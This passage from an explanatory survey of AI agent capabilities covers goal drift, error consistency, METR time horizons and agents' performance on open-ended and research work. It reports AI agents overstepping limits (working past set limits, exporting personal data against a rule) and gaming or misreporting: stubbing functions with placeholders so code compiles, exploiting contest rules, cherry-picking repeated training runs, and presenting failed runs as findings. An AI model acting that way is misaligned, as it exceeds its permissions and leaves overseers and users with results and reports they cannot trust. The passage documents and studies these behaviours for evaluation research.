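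Newer models drift much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with seven newer models or variants, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found practically no drift over 30 steps. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued to drift. Reasoning models did better, but only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. When the takeover came after 32 steps of pursuing a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered within ten steps. Several others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, so they had identified the goal but did not fully act on it.

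These results fit the simulator view fairly well, since a model that continues text will tend to keep buying the wrong stocks when given a record of such purchases. Reasoning usually helped, as it did in the adding task. A company that lets one agent finish another's work should still check what the second agent inherits, especially if the first was a weaker model.

But copying can't explain all drift, because agents abandon some rules more readily than the opposite rules. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming jobs in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One rule put speed ahead of security by telling the agent to skip a repeated identity check, while comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini followed it at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth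 job. With the opposite rule, and comments arguing for speed, it hardly drifted. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini also abandoned a rule against anonymising user data but kept a rule that required it. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse, and exported personal data after comments argued that this would help train better models.

For GPT-5 mini, a preference for security predicted its later choices better than the rule did. On Dennett's view, this counts as evidence of a goal that came from training rather than from the prompt. But the strongest comments were notices from security reviewers and legal departments, so an agent could reasonably conclude that its employer's wishes had changed. Saebo and colleagues tested only values related to safety, and agents may not show the same asymmetry with values such as readability and speed.

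### Consistent and random errors

An agent that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while one that can't hold on to any goal should fail in a different way on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore ran models many times on the same task and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

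Suppose an agent's code passes a test in nine runs out of ten. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.9, so bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Variance makes up 90% of the total, so the error is mostly random. If the code never passes, the error is all bias, which means it is entirely consistent. An agent that lacks the skill to fix a bug will also fail every time, so a consistent error needn't come from a wrong goal.

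Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about how an AI should behave, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. In every setting, the random share of the error rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

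Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained this result by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a clearly higher random share, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that length causes the randomness, because the model's reasoning may go off track first and then run long.

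As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Total error fell in both cases. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

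Averaging several answers reduced the random part, as theory predicts. In the example above, averaging nine independent results would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the random share from 90% to 50%. An agent can't average its actions if each one changes the world, but it can sometimes correct a bad one afterwards.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that is random. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that this share can be near 100% for a model with almost no error, and that a rock counts as perfectly coherent. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Sohl-Dickstein,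 one of the study's researchers, replied to another critic that companies work to reduce total error and put little pressure on how much of it is random. He also expects smarter models to act more like optimisers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve.

The study's tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had not meaningfully rewarded anything else. They accept that if training does reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. The results are therefore good evidence that long runs make agents less predictable, but weak evidence about which goals agents learn from training.

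### Persistence and motive

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and the company's later incident reports describe agents that kept working on a task past the limits set for them. This persistence is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model only continues text, without pursuing a goal. An observer who knew the task could predict what the agents would do even after the obvious ways to complete it were no longer available, which on Dennett's view is a reason to ascribe a goal to them.

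A model's persistence at a task doesn't reveal why it persisted. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI had trained one such model to keep working for long periods without giving up. The model may have learned persistence as a habit, or treated its instructions as permission to go further than anyone intended. It may also have been pursuing something that usually comes with a finished task, such as a high score. Its actions could look the same in each case.

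Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. Everitt and colleagues note that goal-directed behaviour depends on the value of the result, while habits are fairly insensitive to it. One could test for this by telling the agent working on the web shop, halfway through, that a colleague has already fixed the bug. If it confirms this and keeps editing the code, habit is the likelier explanation. If it stops, it was responding to the state of the task, but the test doesn't show whether it wanted working code or only the user's approval.

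## How long a task can they complete?

Scores on Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and Vending-Bench are hard to compare because each test has its own scale, and a score of 65% means little to anyone who doesn't know the tasks. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for the same work. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The best agents' time horizons rose from about four minutes in 2023 to about a working week in late 2026, though there is disagreement about how literally to take these figures.

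### From timing people to fitting a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases a task's length on how long skilled people take to complete it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task.

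Next, the agent attempts every task, normally six times, within a limit on tokens and time. A program scores each run, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. To find the horizon at a success rate q, we set p equal to q and solve for t:

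log₂ t = (α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β

Suppose the fit gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. At q = 50%, the logarithm on the right is zero, so log₂ t = 7 and the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At q = 80%, the logarithm is about 1.39, so log₂ t = 4.69 and the horizon is about 26 minutes. The same agent's horizon is therefore about two hours or less than half an hour, depending on the success rate required.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work on its own. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. Running for three days on a job that takes a person an hour would not give an agent a three-day horizon.

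Joining short tasks together does not make a long one. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share the work. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### From minutes to a working week

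METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the calculation does not use release dates, so the method does not assume exponential growth.

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The new version, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the others.

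The new tasks changed the results for individual models a lot. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. Growth looked faster because old models scored lower and new ones higher. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had a fairly small effect. METR attributes the faster trend mainly to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

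The table gives the January estimates for five models and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
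| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The top of the interval is roughly three to four times the bottom for the first five models, but more than twelve times the bottom for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The collection has few very long tasks, the times humans need for them are more often guesses, and Opus 4.6 solved so many of the tasks that the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of results. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for the model, then corrected a curve-fitting mistake in early March.

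METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build much longer ones. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about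 a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months. Even people who follow these figures closely expected slower growth. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance to anything above 40 hours, the length of a working week.

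The trend is more reliable than the exact figure. In January, changing the tasks alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the November figure also comes from a changed set of tasks. Evidence from outside METR supports the faster growth since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability around the time reasoning models arrived, but it adds that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

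### Does an agent have a half-life?

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so it matters how quickly the horizon shrinks when the required rate goes up. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains that Ord found METR's early data to fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

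S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon. This is the earlier formula for compounding errors, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Solving for t at other success rates gives

- 80% horizon = h × log₂(1/0.80) ≈ 0.32h
- 99% horizon = h × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.015h

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 3.9 hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

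The next table compares this model with the logistic curve from the example above. Both have a 50% horizon of 128 minutes.

| Human time | Logistic curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 32 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 2.1 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8.5 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 34 hours | 8% | almost 0% |

The half-life model predicts higher success rates on short tasks and much lower ones on long tasks. In practice, the two kinds of curve can be hard to tell apart. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both to results on a collection of mathematical problems, and they gave nearly the same ranking of language models and horizons of similar size. The paper concludes that such horizons summarise results on one benchmark and don't show how a model's reasoning breaks down.

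GPT-5 doesn't fit the half-life model well. Its first published horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Given that 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.32, but the actual ratio was 0.18.

When GPT-5 attempts the same task repeatedly, it tends to succeed every time or fail every time. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range around GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would have ended the same way on only about 3% of the tasks, rather than about two thirds. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across METR's data. In 83% of all sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome, while a statistical model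 that treats runs as independent predicts about 60%.

A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and only partly luck. Users who learn which jobs fall into the reliable third can hand those over with more confidence than the half-life model would justify. Retrying the remaining jobs helps less than that model predicts, because many of them fail every time.

This finding is consistent with a weaker form of Ord's idea, in which the failure rate stays constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose that the agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. It completes 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. The first hour of task length therefore reduces its success rate by 42%, and the second hour reduces the remaining rate by only 23%. These averages would make the agent seem less likely to fail as it goes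 on, although its failure rate never changes on any task. The average failure rate falls because the agent fails most of the tasks with the short half-life early, so the tasks it is still succeeding at are mostly those with the long one.

Analysts later fitted more flexible curves, in which a shape of 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower shape means a falling one. They got shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded, in words that Zhao quotes, that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the logistic curve can't establish this. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, the same curve could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or from tasks on which the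 failure rate rises.

Repeated runs give some evidence of whether failure rates change during a task. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon for succeeding in all four runs is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single run. It would be four times shorter if each task had its own constant failure rate and long tasks had the same mix of failure rates as short ones. A ratio below four suggests that failure rates rise during a task, the opposite of Ord's later view.

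But that inference also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on two open reasoning models, using a task whose steps a program could check. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of this effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the longer task's prompt. An agent may therefore do badly on long tasks because they are harder from the start, rather than because it gets worse as it works. Nobody knows yet whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls within a real task, so Ord's factors of 0.32 and 0.015 are best treated as rough guides.

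METR doesn't report a 99% horizon to check the smaller factor against. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are very similar.

### Does every extra minute make a task harder?

The logistic curve treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI and how that difficulty depends on human time. They found that each doubling adds about the same difficulty over most of the range, but that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes.

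Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. Their curves changed the estimated horizons most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the correction affects the historical trend more than the estimates for today's best models.

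The flat stretch still matters because nobody knows whether there is another one at longer task lengths. If 50-hour tasks turn out to be only slightly harder for models than 20-hour tasks, a small gain in ability could more than double the horizon. If they turn out to be much harder, real progress would barely lengthen it. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that benchmark scores may show which model is better without showing by how much. If so, we can't use them to measure how fast AI is improving.

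Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. So METR's chart seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where the conversion into minutes is off.

### How accurate are the human times?

METR's figure for how long a task takes a human typically rests on about four attempts, not all of them successful. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Its analysis treats all these times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included.

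The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. People differ widely in how fast they work. If METR's contractors as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as two people usually differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, and the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 could be 5 hours or 28. Such an error would not affect the growth rate, because it would multiply old and new horizons by the same number.

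Horizon estimates also depend on how people's failed attempts are counted. Suppose two engineers finish a task in two hours, and two others give up after six. METR counts only the successes, so it records two hours, but an employer who hired one of the four at random should expect the work to take longer. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short. The newest models would then have longer horizons than the chart shows, and the doubling time would be shorter than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not check for this bias without more data from METR.

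METR's pay scheme also tends to shorten the recorded times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that contractors earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than everyone else who tried the task. METR says this pushes its estimates towards a lower bound.

### Newcomers and tidy tasks

METR's contractors have never seen the project before, which makes the times longer. In the web shop, the engineer who wrote the code for order totals might correct the discount in five minutes, while a contractor would need an hour to find the right file and understand it. METR would record a one-hour task, but an agent that completed it would save the shop only five minutes of its engineer's time.

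METR accepts this point and says that its times probably overestimate what an expert needs. It advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. This comparison is fair in that the agent also starts without knowledge of the project. But it means that a company can't hand eight hours of an experienced employee's work to an agent with an eight-hour horizon.

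Critics also object that the tasks are too tidy. Each one is self-contained, has a clearly stated goal, and has a program to check the result. Most jobs involve other people, and have goals that no program can check. METR rates its tasks for 16 kinds of messiness. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than 8.

METR's own results support the objection. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In a later one, their success rate dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The horizon is better evidence about well-specified software work, where it has grown quickly, than about work in general.

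Naam (2026) extends this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that projected horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is serious, but Naam's source inferred the projected horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, rather than taking them from METR measurements. The 80% horizon is also especially sensitive to how it is calculated. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which it changes by about a factor of ten, depending on whether the calculation allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

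### Horizons in other kinds of work

When METR applied its method to domains outside software, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects an AI system's horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model that can do a week of programming might manage only minutes of some other kind of work, so a single figure can't describe how long a task a general agent can complete.

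Human time may be the wrong measure in some domains. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on tasks that require understanding video. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time poorly predicted success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

When task length only weakly predicts success, a horizon can be very misleading. Suppose a model completes 55% of one-minute tasks and 45% of 17-hour tasks. Its curve is almost flat and crosses 50% at about half an hour. If a new version's success rate is five percentage points higher at every length, its curve crosses 50% at 17 hours, so its horizon is about 32 times as long.

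## How well do they do open-ended and real work?

The working-week horizon comes mostly from software tasks whose results a program can check. In much paid work, a person has to judge whether a chart is clear, whether an experiment answers the question or whether a client will accept a design. In 2026 agents finished a programming project that would have taken a small team a year. But the best models still fell short of one employer's standard for its staff on much smaller office tasks.

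### Rewriting Bun

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and the work took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

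Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so this account isn't neutral. But the new version is in everyday use. Sumner says Claude Code has run on it since June, and another developer, Simon Willison (2026), found signs of it in an installed copy of Claude Code.

Claude wrote the code, while Sumner made the decisions that shaped the project. Sumner chose to translate everything at once and to keep the structure of the old program, so that the team would still understand it. In about three hours of discussion, Sumner and Claude produced a guide to how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections.

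When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of the code. At one point Claude had to get every part of the program to compile, meaning the computer would accept it as valid code. Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, so the code compiled but no longer did its job. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

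Bun's existing tests made this way of working possible. They are written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old program and the new one. On Linux they make about 1.4 million checks. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and Sumner accepted the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms. The old program also defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide what a good version of Bun would be.

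Even these tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one of them, a line of code both checked a value and added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users get, so the file was added to the list only in the developers' version.

### Doing Epoch's work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, most of which has no reference answer. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres and designing research projects. The six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

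In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. According to the paper, Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

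A score of 65% makes a model seem closer to finishing a job than it is, because the risks of missing each requirement add up, as the risks of error do over a long task. A model with a 65% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements will meet all ten about 1% of the time. The requirements it misses may also be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

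GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code worked, and a program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have passed the work. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one.

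The same conclusion holds for newer models. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, even though the two in the title lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

These results come from a few tasks at one organisation, with a single attempt at each, so small differences between models mean little. The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The scores therefore leave out some of the work AI already does. They are good evidence that the remaining tasks are hard, but they don't measure what share of Epoch's work a model could do.

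### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models rated arguments worse than people did.

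The first result doesn't show how far the models fell short, because "not useful" covers both a design that needs one more revision and one that makes no sense. Kinniment and colleagues describe the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Rating arguments raises a different problem, because no program can establish the correct rating. METR has used LMCA, a collection of rated conceptual arguments, in several evaluations, including its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). If models are scored against human ratings, a model that disagrees with the raters loses points even when it has noticed something they missed. This matters little while models are clearly worse than people, but it would be hard to recognise a model that was better than the raters.

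METR (2026) saw the same contrast within a single model in June. It tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, however, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions in the software tasks.

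METR (2026) judged the later Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, along with information from Anthropic. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

### Doing AI research

Models have become very good at training networks quickly, which is a research task with a fixed target. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single graphics processor. Claude Fable 5 beat the existing record but also exploited gaps in the rules. Even with a fixed target, someone had to check whether a faster time was a real improvement.

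Models do worse when they have to find the improvement themselves and report honestly on whether it works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and had to invent a new method for training language models. Epoch compared their methods with SDPO, a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

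On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and with equal training time the figure fell to 15%. The improvement also seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models reported better results than this, partly because they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good ones. If a useless method's score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

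A lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about SDPO during training, but they still didn't match the original result. Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out remain difficult.

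The test is also hard because it compares models with a success that SDPO's inventors chose to publish. Most researchers with the same budget would probably fail to invent something as good. Epoch did not give human researchers the same task, so 15% of SDPO's gain doesn't show that a model has 15% of a typical researcher's ability.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), took two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. An agent investigated each question and wrote a paper, which the original researchers judged. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second model with a different scaffold failed in much the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the team, part of a Princeton evaluation project called CRUX, recorded its predictions before the runs.

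Using unpublished work is a good way to keep the answers out of the models' training data, but it also means the judges had their own answer in mind and may have been hard on other approaches. With only two questions, the study can show which kinds of failure occur but not how often.

These failures do not contradict the record in the image-classifier contest, where a model only had to make an existing network train faster and could measure its progress with a clock. The agents in the Kirgis study had to produce a whole paper that specialists would accept. In Epoch's test, a model had to find an idea worth testing, build it, recognise when it had failed and report the failure truthfully. A model can be excellent at one of these stages and still produce a poor result because it fails at another.

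GPT-5.6 Sol did well at research that relied on known methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that it post-trained another OpenAI model after a fairly vague prompt. AI companies need a lot of this work, so a model that can't invent a method like SDPO may still speed up research considerably.

### Two pictures of paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture, 3D models, video, audio and web apps. People compare each result with a professional's version, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent reached 2.5% when the test came out. By the summer of 2026, the rate was 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase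 in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so not all of the sixfold increase comes from the models.

OpenAI's GDPval looks far more favourable to AI. It covers 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI released the test in September 2025, about a month before the Remote Labor Index came out with its figure of 2.5%. The best model at GDPval's release did at least as well as the professional on almost half of the tasks.

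Grading can't explain much of this difference, because both tests use human judges to compare the AI's work with a professional's. The tasks explain more of it. Most GDPval tasks call for a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, and the model gets a clear request with the necessary files. An agent can produce all of these by writing text and code. To produce a freelance animation or building design, it has to use specialised programs, make many files fit together, and check the result by eye or ear. Low scores on the Remote Labor Index may therefore reflect trouble with images and sound as much as poor judgement.

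A test's average score also depends on how its tasks are chosen. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to GDPval choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI affects some fields far more than others. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. An employer would therefore learn more from the scores in its own field than from any of these averages.

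### Missing judgement or missing context?

Models may do better on checkable work than on open-ended work because developers can't easily train judgement. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a program that can score each attempt, and no program can score a choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. If this explanation is right, models should do worse on open-ended tasks even when they have all the information they need.

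Several results fit this prediction. Epoch gave its models the same kind of background for every task, and they did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments. Astra had access to its own failed runs when it mistook them for a discovery. Rating a philosophical argument also takes little inside knowledge.

The other explanation is that the models in these tests lack knowledge that employees have. Experienced staff remember which charts their readers misunderstood and which experiments their colleagues have already tried. METR's researchers know which evaluations they still need, and a model without this knowledge could design a sound evaluation that nobody there wants. Epoch's models had roughly the background of a new employee, but a new employee can ask colleagues questions and revise a first draft after comments. The models could do neither, so Epoch measured them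 under harder conditions than its own staff normally face.

Missing context probably explains some of the failures, but it is a poor explanation for the worst ones. The chart was cluttered despite many examples of Epoch's style, and knowledge of SDPO did not enable the newer models to match it. The first explanation also needs refining, because choosing what to try in the image-classifier contest takes judgement too, and Fable 5 did very well there. Models may be able to learn judgement where somebody can eventually score the outcome, and have trouble mainly where the only standard is whether an experienced person finds the work useful.

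People still supply more judgement than their share of the decisions suggests. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said in June that humans make only a single-digit percentage of the "directional decisions" in work with Claude. In the Bun rewrite, Sumner's share must also have been tiny, since the copies of Claude produced more than 6,000 sets of changes. But he chose to translate everything at once, set the rules for doing so and ordered the copies to stop filling the program with placeholders.

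## How should a test of general agency be built?

In 2026 agents rewrote a program of half a million lines, yet the best models drew charts that an employer would have rejected. Such results don't show where an agent's abilities came from, or whether an agent that failed a task was unable to do it. These questions need different tests. To learn which training produces an ability, researchers have to train many models that differ in one respect at a time. They don't need to vary the training to find out whether a particular model has the ability, but they do have to test it under conditions that let it perform at its best, and check that its score reflects the ability they meant to measure.

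### Which training produces the ability?

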